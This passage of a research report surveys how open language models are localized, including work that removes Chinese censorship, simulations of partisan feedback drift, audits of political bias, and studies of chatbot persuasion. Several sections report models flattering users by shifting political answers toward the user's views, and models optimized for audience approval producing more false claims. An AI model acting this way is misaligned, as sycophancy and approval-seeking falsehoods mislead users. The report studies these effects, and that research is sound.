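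In the Brazilian experiment, a brief description of the user in the system prompt shifted all 21 models' political answers. Retrieval probably explains the milder answers on Moonshot's website. But a model's original behaviour can return when a user asks about something that the system prompt or the retrieved documents don't cover.

The cost of training a model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and the version for Southeast Asia received another 100 billion tokens of regional text, according to TechNode (2025). The regional text was 1/360 of the original amount. Fine-tuning is cheaper than this regional training. A developer who used 40,000 example answers of about 1,000 tokens each would need about 40 million tokens, or 1/2,500 of the regional text.

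The subject of the examples can matter more than their number. Naseh and colleagues changed what a model said about Taiwan with only 30 official answers, while billions of words of ordinary Thai or Japanese text might change what it says about Taiwan less.

Developers can also edit the weights directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a project that removed the parameters most associated with censorship in DeepSeek R1. The project reported that the edited model answered politically sensitive questions and kept most of its ability. The paper concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but is also more than a superficial layer over a neutral model.

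### Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi found 19 derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek that six Japanese companies had released by the end of July 2025. Qwen was attractive because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. The 19 models were niche, with about 134,000 downloads in total.

To adapt a Qwen model for Japan, a developer typically continues its training on Japanese web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, and often fine-tunes it afterwards. Ito and Takaguchi tested four such models, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama, on 300 questions from the practice set for China's compliance test. The questions dealt with overthrowing the government, harming China's security or image, and splitting the country. They then searched the answers for set phrases, counting "Sorry" or "cannot answer" as a refusal and "As an AI language model"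 as hedging.

| Model | Group | Answers that refused or hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Chinese | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Chinese | 44.7% |
| Baichuan 7B | Chinese | 0% |
| Model A | Japanese derivative | 0% |
| Model B | Japanese derivative | 0% |
| Model C | Japanese derivative | 11.0% |
| Model D | Japanese derivative | 35.7% |
| Llama 13B | Western | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Western | 21.3% |

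The average refusal rate fell from 40.7% for the Chinese models to 11.7% for the derivatives, which suggests that local training can remove most of a Chinese model's refusals, even when it is mainly meant to improve the model's Japanese. This drop may understate the change, because the nine Qwen models in the test averaged 54%.

However, Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four derivatives or match them with the models they came from, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models in two versions, one from before post-training and one from after. A Japanese company that started from the earlier version may have had few refusals to remove.

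Model D accounts for most of the remaining 11.7%. Without it, the derivatives would average 3.7%, below the Western average of 5.8%. All four had continued their training on Japanese text, so that step alone cannot explain why two models never refused and one refused often. Ito and Takaguchi could not identify what made the difference.

Searching for phrases also misses some of the most political answers. Model C told the user that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", and model D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither answer, as translated in the paper, contains an apology or a stock phrase, so the search would have classified both as ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues found that models asked in Chinese tend to deflect sensitive requests more and refuse them less, so a count of refusals would be too low.

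The method can also overcount. One question asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might refuse to answer it. This may explain many of Llama 2 13B's refusals. A score of zero also does not prove that a model gave good answers, since the older Llama models sometimes gave irrelevant ones. However, Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers and confirmed that two of the derivatives had lost much of their Chinese political character.

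The questions in this test were all in Chinese, whereas a Japanese company's customers mostly write in Japanese. DeepSeek R1's political training had less effect in Korean and Farsi than in Chinese, so Japanese users may see fewer official statements than the test suggests.

A Japanese government programme has registered some of the 19 models as "domestic base models". Ito and Takaguchi say this label requires caution. In a July 2025 presentation, *中国におけるLLMの安全政策と検閲*, they argued that developers should keep fine-tuning Chinese models, but that the models' politics could become a serious problem in news and education.

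### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, the San Francisco search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to eWeek, Perplexity wanted R1's reasoning ability for its own products but said it first had to reduce the model's bias and censorship.

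The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that China censors and gathered 40,000 prompts about them to retrain the model, but did not disclose where the new answers came from. On the download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes the retrained model's information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". It bases this on tests in which people and AI models judged answers to more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Perplexity also found that the retraining had not reduced the model's mathematical and reasoning ability.

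Independent tests support the claim about censorship better than the claim about accuracy. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 English questions that the original R1 had failed, and it showed none of R1's refusals or stock official statements. But two AI judges rated its factual accuracy at only 41.8% and 37.5%. The judges may have been wrong or very strict, but answering every question does not necessarily make a model reliable.

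The China Media Project (2025) tried Perplexity's free version in early 2025. The English answers on most contentious subjects had become more nuanced, but the Chinese answers were largely unchanged. They still included praise for the government's record in Xinjiang and the claim that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

A technical fault may explain part of this. To save money, companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics, while the full-precision copy refused none. One plausible reason is that retraining changes most weights only slightly, so rounding can undo some of the changes.

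Perplexity had tested the full-precision model during development but served customers a compressed version. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, after the China Media Project's test. But compression affected both English and Chinese answers, so it does not explain why only the English ones had improved.

In autumn 2025, R1 1776's download page showed about 57,000 downloads in the previous month, and other developers had fine-tuned the model 11 times. But Perplexity had already withdrawn it from its developer service that August because newer models had overtaken it. A company that wants an uncensored version of a Chinese model has to repeat the retraining each time it moves to a new release.

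Some companies leave the retraining to their customers. The American chip maker Nvidia began offering R1 to businesses in January 2025 through software that cost $4,500 a year per processor. The China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had changed the model's politics, and the trial version produced output calling Taiwan's "reunification" with China unstoppable. Nvidia describes trustworthy AI as a responsibility it shares with the developers who use its products.

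### Starting from someone else's weights or answers

Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained a model on R1's answers in January 2025. When the China Media Project asked the model about Taiwan, its answer recommended an open mind but then stated firmly that the island belongs to China. R1's answers may not have caused this, because Bespoke had started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

In a distillation experiment, CTGT started from different weights, training OpenAI's gpt-oss on DeepSeek's answers. The resulting model still behaved like gpt-oss, according to CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. Together, the two cases suggest that a local developer who wants to avoid Chinese positions should worry more about the weights it starts from than about the answers it trains on.

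Rager and colleagues also tested a model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama on R1's answers. It refused to discuss Taiwan, protests and other subjects that the original Llama discussed freely. By contrast, Naseh and colleagues found that such models failed at most 0.3% of their questions. The difference in methods may partly explain the conflicting results, since Rager and colleagues searched for subjects the model would refuse, while Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of questions.

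### National models on foreign bases

Singapore has put S$70 million into a national programme whose models include SEA-LION, a family for Southeast Asian languages. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, a minister describes SEA-LION as grounded in the region rather than as a competitor to the world's most capable models. AI Singapore, the organisation in charge, trained its first small models from scratch in 2023 and then switched to building on foreign base models.

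GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions of SEA-LION built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, although news reports in November 2025 described a switch from Meta's models to Qwen. Using several base models lets AI Singapore compare them and depend less on any one exporter.

There is little sign that AI Singapore checks what political leanings SEA-LION inherits from other models. It built a May 2026 version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, on one Qwen model and trained it on the outputs of a larger one. The documentation lists tests of translation, reasoning, cultural knowledge and toxic language detection, among others, but none of political answers. AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to developers. Speakers of Vietnamese and Filipino, two of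 the languages the model covers, might well ask it who owns the islands in the South China Sea, but none of the listed tests is designed to show whose position it takes.

Alibaba Cloud advertises that the earlier SEA-LION based on Qwen3-32B runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. At the usual precision, 32 billion parameters need 64 gigabytes, so laptop users must be running a compressed copy. The experience with R1 1776 suggests that the results of any future political test of the full model may not hold for that copy.

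Uganda's Sunflower model shows what developers can overlook when language is their main aim. *Sunflower* (2025) explains that the developers built the model on Qwen 3 to cover the country's 40 or so languages, whereas ChatGPT officially supported only 59 languages worldwide. The Ugandan government worked on it with Sunbird AI, a local non-profit.

When the China Media Project questioned Sunflower in Luganda, the model gave a balanced account of Taiwan's history. But it called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics, denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator and portrayed competition from Chinese businesses positively. These positions evidently carried over from other languages, since few people, if any, had written official Chinese statements in Luganda.

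Sunflower's answers were also favorable to Uganda's own politicians. Alibaba's Qwen models readily mention the controversy over the high pay of Ugandan members of parliament, but Sunflower attributed the pay to hard work and the need to attract talent. This difference could be deliberate or come from the local texts used in training. The China Media Project asked each question only three times and published no rates, so its findings don't show how often the models give such answers.

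The Japanese company Sakana AI built its Namazu model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and tuned it to refuse less and show less bias. Sakana reports that the score rose from 34.1% to 56.3% on its own test of whether answers avoid favouring one country's values. It gives no scores for other companies' models, so it is hard to say how good 56.3% is. But the test shows that a local developer can measure the bias it inherits from a base model, and that careful tuning may remove only part of it.

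Chinese companies adapt foreign models too. Alibaba built SeaLLM on Meta's Llama 2 and adjusted it to Southeast Asian customs and legal requirements, according to NVIDIA's *Regional LLMs SEA-LION and SeaLLM Serve Languages and Cultures of Southeast Asia*. A regional model's politics can therefore reflect an American base model, a Chinese developer and the laws of several countries.

### Models trained from nothing

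Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and released it in September 2025. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can look for the source of a political answer. For controversial subjects, they based part of the post-training on a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus.

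This gives the Swiss developers more control than AI Singapore has over a model derived from Qwen, but not complete control, because much of Apertus's training text comes from the public web, which includes state media and American opinion.

Few countries can afford to train a model from scratch, and such a model is usually less capable than the best open models. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3-32B. A ministry that wants the most useful assistant for its staff may prefer to adapt a stronger foreign model, even if it knows less about what went into it.

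Governments also differ on which models count as domestic. Japan's programme accepted models derived from Qwen, but South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from its national model competition in January 2026 after finding that the company had reused a trained component from Qwen. That component processed images, so it probably had little influence on the model's political answers. Rules about origin can protect a country's technical independence without indicating anything about a model's values.

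### What American companies will change

OpenAI's programme OpenAI for Countries offers governments local versions of its technology. In Estonia, the company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the national curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The company must also identify anything it adds.

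In a separate document, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. If the company keeps these promises, a user in a country with strict laws will at least know that an answer is incomplete.

OpenAI's promises about facts and transparency apply to products it offers directly to consumers. A wider set of rules covers every use of its models and forbids helping with persecution, mass surveillance or the erosion of civic participation. These rules would not obviously stop a government from commissioning a model that presents the government's record favourably.

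A project in the United Arab Emirates may test that gap. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's limits, reported that the company was working with G42 on a fine-tuned model for the Emirati government. The model would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not final, and OpenAI may not deliver what the UAE hopes for.

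OpenAI planned to keep offering its global ChatGPT to the Emirati public, restricting it where local law requires and notifying users when it does. It chose to fine-tune the government's version because full retraining would cost too much. Emirati officials and the public could therefore get different political answers from the same underlying model.

Google changed what its chatbot answers after a complaint from a government. In February 2024, Gemini told a user in India that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. Weeks later, Google began blocking Gemini from answering questions about India's elections, and it applied similar limits in other countries that year. Google had announced election restrictions in December 2023, before the complaint, so the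 law was probably not the only reason for them.

Like the edits that film studios made for China, Gemini's election limits affected users outside the sensitive markets that prompted them. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, favours restrictions that apply only where a law requires them. Local restrictions protect users from other countries' censorship, but they also make a model's answers vary more between countries.

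### Local versions of a few shared models

So far, localization has mostly meant adding local language and knowledge to a small number of shared base models. The Japanese derivatives came from two Chinese model families, SEA-LION has four foreign base models, and Uganda used Qwen. Qwen was also the base for 69% of new derivatives worldwide in February 2026. Deeper adaptation seldom earns back its cost in small markets.

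Adaptation can change a model's values considerably. Silma, which is derived from Google's Gemma, was one of the two Gulf models at the conservative end of Buyl and colleagues' scale, while Google's Gemini was the most progressive American model in the study. The language of the questions, which also affected the results, may explain some of the difference.

Deliberate political changes tend to concern a few subjects that a government or company cares about, such as Taiwan for Perplexity or the monarchy's reputation in the UAE. Few developers have a reason to check how their model answers questions about divorce or how strictly to raise a child. Localization may therefore make answers about national politics differ more between countries, while the shared base model keeps answers about everyday morals similar.

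Nobody has properly tested whether adapting a model for a local market changes the values it expresses. A researcher could give Qwen and its derivatives from Japan, Singapore and Uganda the same value survey in the same languages. If each derivative's answers differed from Qwen's by no more than Qwen's own answers vary when the questions are reworded, the local adaptations would be mostly superficial.

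Local developers who build on a shared base model also inherit changes they did not choose. Alibaba's models became stricter about Chinese politics between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A developer that upgraded to get better reasoning or more languages may have picked up the stricter answers too, unless it tested for them or its own training removed them.

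## Experiments on model choice, user feedback and political drift

A model's politics can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings from users, so if conservatives used one model and liberals another, each model might slowly learn the views of its users. Törnberg and colleagues call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral" and name three conditions for it: people with different politics must choose different models, their feedback must make the models' views diverge, and people must respond to the new differences when they next choose a model. Most of the experiments on these conditions involve American parties.

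### Politics and the choice of a model

Five of the six researchers who described the spiral also ran an experiment on model choice, which Törnberg and colleagues summarise. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices grew from 10.3 percentage points in the first task to 19.9 in the paid one. Payment may not have caused the increase, since participants had also seen more of the models by then.

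Participants returned 71% of the time to a model they had already preferred, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. Half of them saw brand names and half saw neutral labels, and the reported estimates imply return rates of about 77% and 65% respectively. Brand names therefore explain only part of the loyalty, and some of it may reflect satisfaction with the answers.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information ...*, let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking bots. Both ran on the same OpenAI model, but one searched outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC and the other searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The menu listed the outlets, which made the bots' politics much more obvious than an ordinary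 chatbot's, so these figures probably overstate how much people in the market choose chatbots by their politics.

People also choose AI models along party lines outside experiments. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, so the choice of bot often affected the verdict.

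Party seems to matter less at work. According to *The Politics of AI*, which uses a Gallup panel of workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education. This comparison doesn't cover which model workers use, but employers often choose the model for them.

### Training two copies on opposite feedback

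Törnberg and colleagues tested whether an audience can change a model. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic, and another copy on feedback from one that was 90% Republican. The audiences' opinions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

The training used 500 questions on which the parties disagree. The model wrote eight answers to each, and 50 simulated users marked the answer most popular in their party as best and the least popular as worst. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

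Both copies of each model then answered 160 new questions that divide the parties. The copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 40.9% of them, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The researchers ran the procedure five times for each model, and in all 15 runs the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

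The drift could spread to subjects missing from the training. When the researchers left out a whole subject area, such as foreign policy, the Qwen copies still differed on 34–40% of questions in that area, averaged over four areas. Mistral's copies showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare.

Several features of the experiment exaggerate the effect. Simulated users always followed their party's majority, so if 55% of Democrats favoured one of two answers, every simulated Democrat favoured it. The training was also intense. With gentler settings, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. The experiment did not include two copies trained on identical feedback, so chance may account for some of the differences, though not for their consistent political direction.

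A smaller test suggests that replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population could help. The test used a model with half a billion parameters and had only one run per condition.

| Share of feedback drawn from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

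The table also allows a rough estimate of the drift under more realistic sorting. If two equally large parties chose between two models with a 19.9-point gap, each model's audience would split about 60 to 40. Mixing a 90/10 audience with three times as many people from an evenly divided population gives the same split, and in that row the copies differed on 10.0% of questions. With the level of sorting seen in the choice experiment, the drift might therefore be about a third as large as with 90/10 audiences.

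### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues put choice and feedback together in a simulation with 5,000 users, four models and 100 rounds. Users and models have positions from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For a user at position x, the appeal of a model at position z is

utility = −α × |x − z| + ρ (only if the user chose this model last time)

where α is how much people care about political fit and ρ is the strength of habit, which the main simulation sets to zero. The logit rule, here extended to several models, turns utility into the probability of choosing a model:

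probability = e^utility / (sum of e^utility over all models)

After each round, every model moves towards the average feedback from its own users:

new z = z + η × (average feedback − z) − λ × z

Here η is how strongly training follows feedback, and λ is a pull back towards a neutral starting point.

A simplified case with two models shows how this works. Half the users are at −0.4 and half at +0.4, and the models start at −0.1 and +0.1. The other settings are the same as in the main simulation (α = 4, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01).

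For a left-wing user, the left model is 0.3 away and the right model 0.5 away. The utilities are −1.2 and −2.0, so the user picks the left model 69% of the time. The left model's audience is then 69% left-wing, with an average position of −0.152. The model moves to

−0.1 + 0.05 × (−0.152 + 0.1) − 0.01 × (−0.1) = −0.1016

The right model moves the same distance the other way, so the gap grows slightly, from 0.200 to 0.203. If people cared half as much about political fit (α = 2), the left model's audience would be only 60% left-wing, with an average position of −0.079. That is closer to the centre than the model is, so the model would move towards the centre, to −0.098, and the gap would shrink.

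In this simplified case, a small gap grows only if α is above (1 + λ/η) / 0.4, which is 3 at these settings. Raising λ to 0.05 increases the threshold to 5. A growing gap stops widening once the models reach about −0.26 and +0.26, which is less extreme than their users. Unlike the newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, the models do not become more extreme than their users, because the models do not compete on price.

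The choice experiment's results fit values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how much people thought the models differed, so they do not establish which side of the threshold the real market is on. Törnberg and colleagues state that the spiral is "not inevitable". In their full simulation, the divergence nearly disappeared when they shuffled the feedback between models or gave every model the same pooled feedback. Adding habit strengthened the divergence.

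The simulation leaves out quality. If the left model in the simplified case is also better, adding 2 to its utility for everyone, it attracts 86% of users. Only 55% of them are left-wing, so the model moves towards the centre, to −0.096. The weaker right model keeps a small audience that is 80% right-wing and moves further right, to 0.106. If a few high-quality models dominate the market, feedback may keep them moderate and push only niche models towards the political extremes.

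### Whether users notice, and what companies do

It is still unclear whether people would sort themselves among models that differ because of feedback. Participants in the choice experiment picked among existing products, and Törnberg and colleagues did not let anyone choose between their two trained copies.

People's opinions of an AI company can also differ from their opinions of its model's answers. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But in a large American study described below, liberals approved of answers from OpenAI's GPT much more than conservatives did.

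Professional testers disagree about how slanted the answers are. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, left out questions about fringe positions and found that only 15.8% of answers did, while 81.1% contained arguments from both sides. If the choice of questions can change the result this much, an ordinary user has little chance of detecting a small drift.

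User feedback has changed a commercial model, though not in a partisan direction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The newsletter post *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* notes that the company promised to rely less on short-term feedback. Companies can therefore interrupt the spiral, at least when the change is obvious enough to cause complaints.

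Grok has undergone the clearest political change of any real product, and the change probably came from its owner, Elon Musk. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably along with politics in Washington. Musk had openly promised a less "woke" model, which is enough to explain the shift without user feedback.

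### Training models to win over an audience

Competition for approval could also make models less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people who compared two messages and chose the one they preferred.

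El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version of the method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to look for false claims. The table gives the results for the second version.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
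|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Populist language in campaign statements also became more common when the models were optimized to appeal to the same audience, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen, a Chinese model, and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama, an American one.

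The paper's summary makes these effects look larger and more consistent than they are. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, while Llama's rate on the same task fell. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

The simulated audience is a more serious weakness. It couldn't return a disappointing product or remember a broken promise, so the models faced no penalty for false claims. One AI system playing 20 characters may also have tastes that real people don't share. El and Zou checked the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't do this for campaign statements or social media posts, so the political results depend entirely on simulated voters and readers.

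### One answer for both sides

A company that sells to everyone has a reason to look for answers that both political sides can accept. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as the one that the two sides approve of most equally, chosen from answers that can't be improved for one side without pleasing the other less.

The experiment tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from Reddit posts. Participants gave their position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

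| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A company with one product and evenly divided customers does best with balanced answers, which earn an average approval of about 0.69, compared with 0.61 for either one-sided answer. If each side could have its own model, average approval would rise to about 0.75, which leaves a small opening for partisan rivals. The opening is wider on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when an answer on abortion included the other side's view, and liberals' approval fell by 14% when an answer on cutting police funding did the same.

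These ratings suggest that most partisans would tolerate a balanced model, but participants did not have to choose between products. *Measuring Perceived Slant* comes closer to measuring demand. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, Republican users became modestly more interested in using them.

Some people may want partisan models to exist. In an article from Stanford's business school, the researcher Andrew Hall says that people would feel "less coerced" if they could choose among models, because no company would dictate values to everyone. He also worries that, given this choice, people would hear only what they already believe.

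### One model, different answers

A company can also please both sides by giving each user a different answer. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned political view through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the answers. On abortion, 0 meant it should always be illegal and 10 meant it should always be legal.

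| Model | Answers that took a position on abortion | Average position, from least to most liberal-leaning result across types of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Too few answers for most types of user |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 0% | None |

GPT-5.5 nearly always gave an opinion, and its opinions moved towards the user's. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek's opinions had the widest range, but that range is based only on the minority of its answers that took a position.

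Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing either. Stray and colleagues recommend something close to this, so a high refusal rate here can reflect balance as well as evasion. Whether a model treats all users alike matters more, and Gemma did this but Claude did not.

All six models adapted their answers to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they all condemned Nazism whatever the user's view. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave everyone nearly the same answer, close to 10, the scientific consensus. Grok averaged 9.6 when it knew nothing about the user but 6.8 with strong sceptics. The models can evidently adapt to users on almost anything, so if they don't on some subjects, that is probably because of how developers trained them.

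An average score can hide a change in how a model treats different groups. Timoneda gave the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the average changed little, from 5.1 to 4.7. But when Grok 3 answered, it shifted towards both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 shifted only towards conservatives.

Tailoring also complicates the usual finding that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, analysed 30,990 responses from six models. They argue that standard political tests partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. A model may give more liberal answers when the tester seems to be a liberal academic than it would give other users.

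Models may also tailor their answers to each user's politics instead of drifting apart. Törnberg and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they trained models on feedback that named each user's party. Mistral, whose copies had drifted apart least in the main experiment, changed its answer on 19–24% of questions depending on the user's party. Qwen, whose copies had drifted apart most, did so on only 3–4%. Each model had only one run, so this could be a coincidence.

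### From American parties to countries

Audiences can be more divided by country than by American political party. ChatGPT isn't available in mainland China, so users there give their feedback mostly to Chinese companies, and an audience split of 90/10 or more is realistic. But China's content rules limit what that feedback can change. In the simulation's terms, they act as a strong pull towards a required position on subjects such as Taiwan, whatever users prefer.

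Outside China, users probably choose models by politics less than participants in the American experiments did, since most programmers who use a Chinese model choose it for its price and ability. A user who rates code gives the developer almost no information about national values.

Much of the feedback also never reaches the original developer. If a Brazilian company runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba does not see how Brazilian users rate the answers unless the company shares that data. Any drift would then appear in the Brazilian company's version, and only if it trained further on the ratings. A global service such as ChatGPT can combine ratings from many countries, much like the pooled feedback that kept the trained copies similar. It is hard to know how much feedback companies pool because they disclose little about it.

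The American left–right scale is a poor guide to politics elsewhere. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies steered left-leaning Japanese voters to the Communist Party, even though other left-leaning parties were available. They trace this to the party's website, which AI systems can read freely, while major Japanese news outlets block them. When the models had no information about a voter's policy views, they showed no uniform left-wing bias. In this case, competing models became alike because they had access to the same sources, not because of users' feedback.

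Tailoring answers to the individual user seems to carry over to other countries more easily. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models in three countries and found that a user's stated ideology affected the answers more than any other personal detail. The size of such effects varied much more by model and topic than by country. Soares and colleagues had found similar shifts in Brazil.

Timoneda also asked about independence for Catalonia, a region of Spain. DeepSeek answered most users and moved towards their side, whether they supported independence or opposed it. A state-aligned model can therefore be flexible about another country's disputes even if its answers about its own government stay fixed. This flexibility should help it sell abroad.

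## Whether using a model changes what people believe

A Chinese model could become popular in every country without making anyone abroad more sympathetic to the Chinese government. Its political slant would spread only if users asked it about political subjects, got slanted answers and accepted them. In most studies of that last step, researchers told chatbots to change people's minds, which differs from ordinary use.

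### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a chosen opinion. The models included several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, shifted opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up on an earlier round of GPT-4o conversations, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

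The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government would therefore not need a leading model to run a persuasion campaign.

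*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 18,978 conversations, newer AI models were more persuasive than political canvassers and world championship debaters. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system only if it was limited to human writing speed and message length. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a study in which chatbots moved American, Canadian and Polish voters during real election campaigns several times more than typical political advertisements do.

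People are harder to influence when they know that a chatbot may try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* by showing some participants a warning before they talked with the chatbot. Users of a state-aligned model normally get no such warning.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

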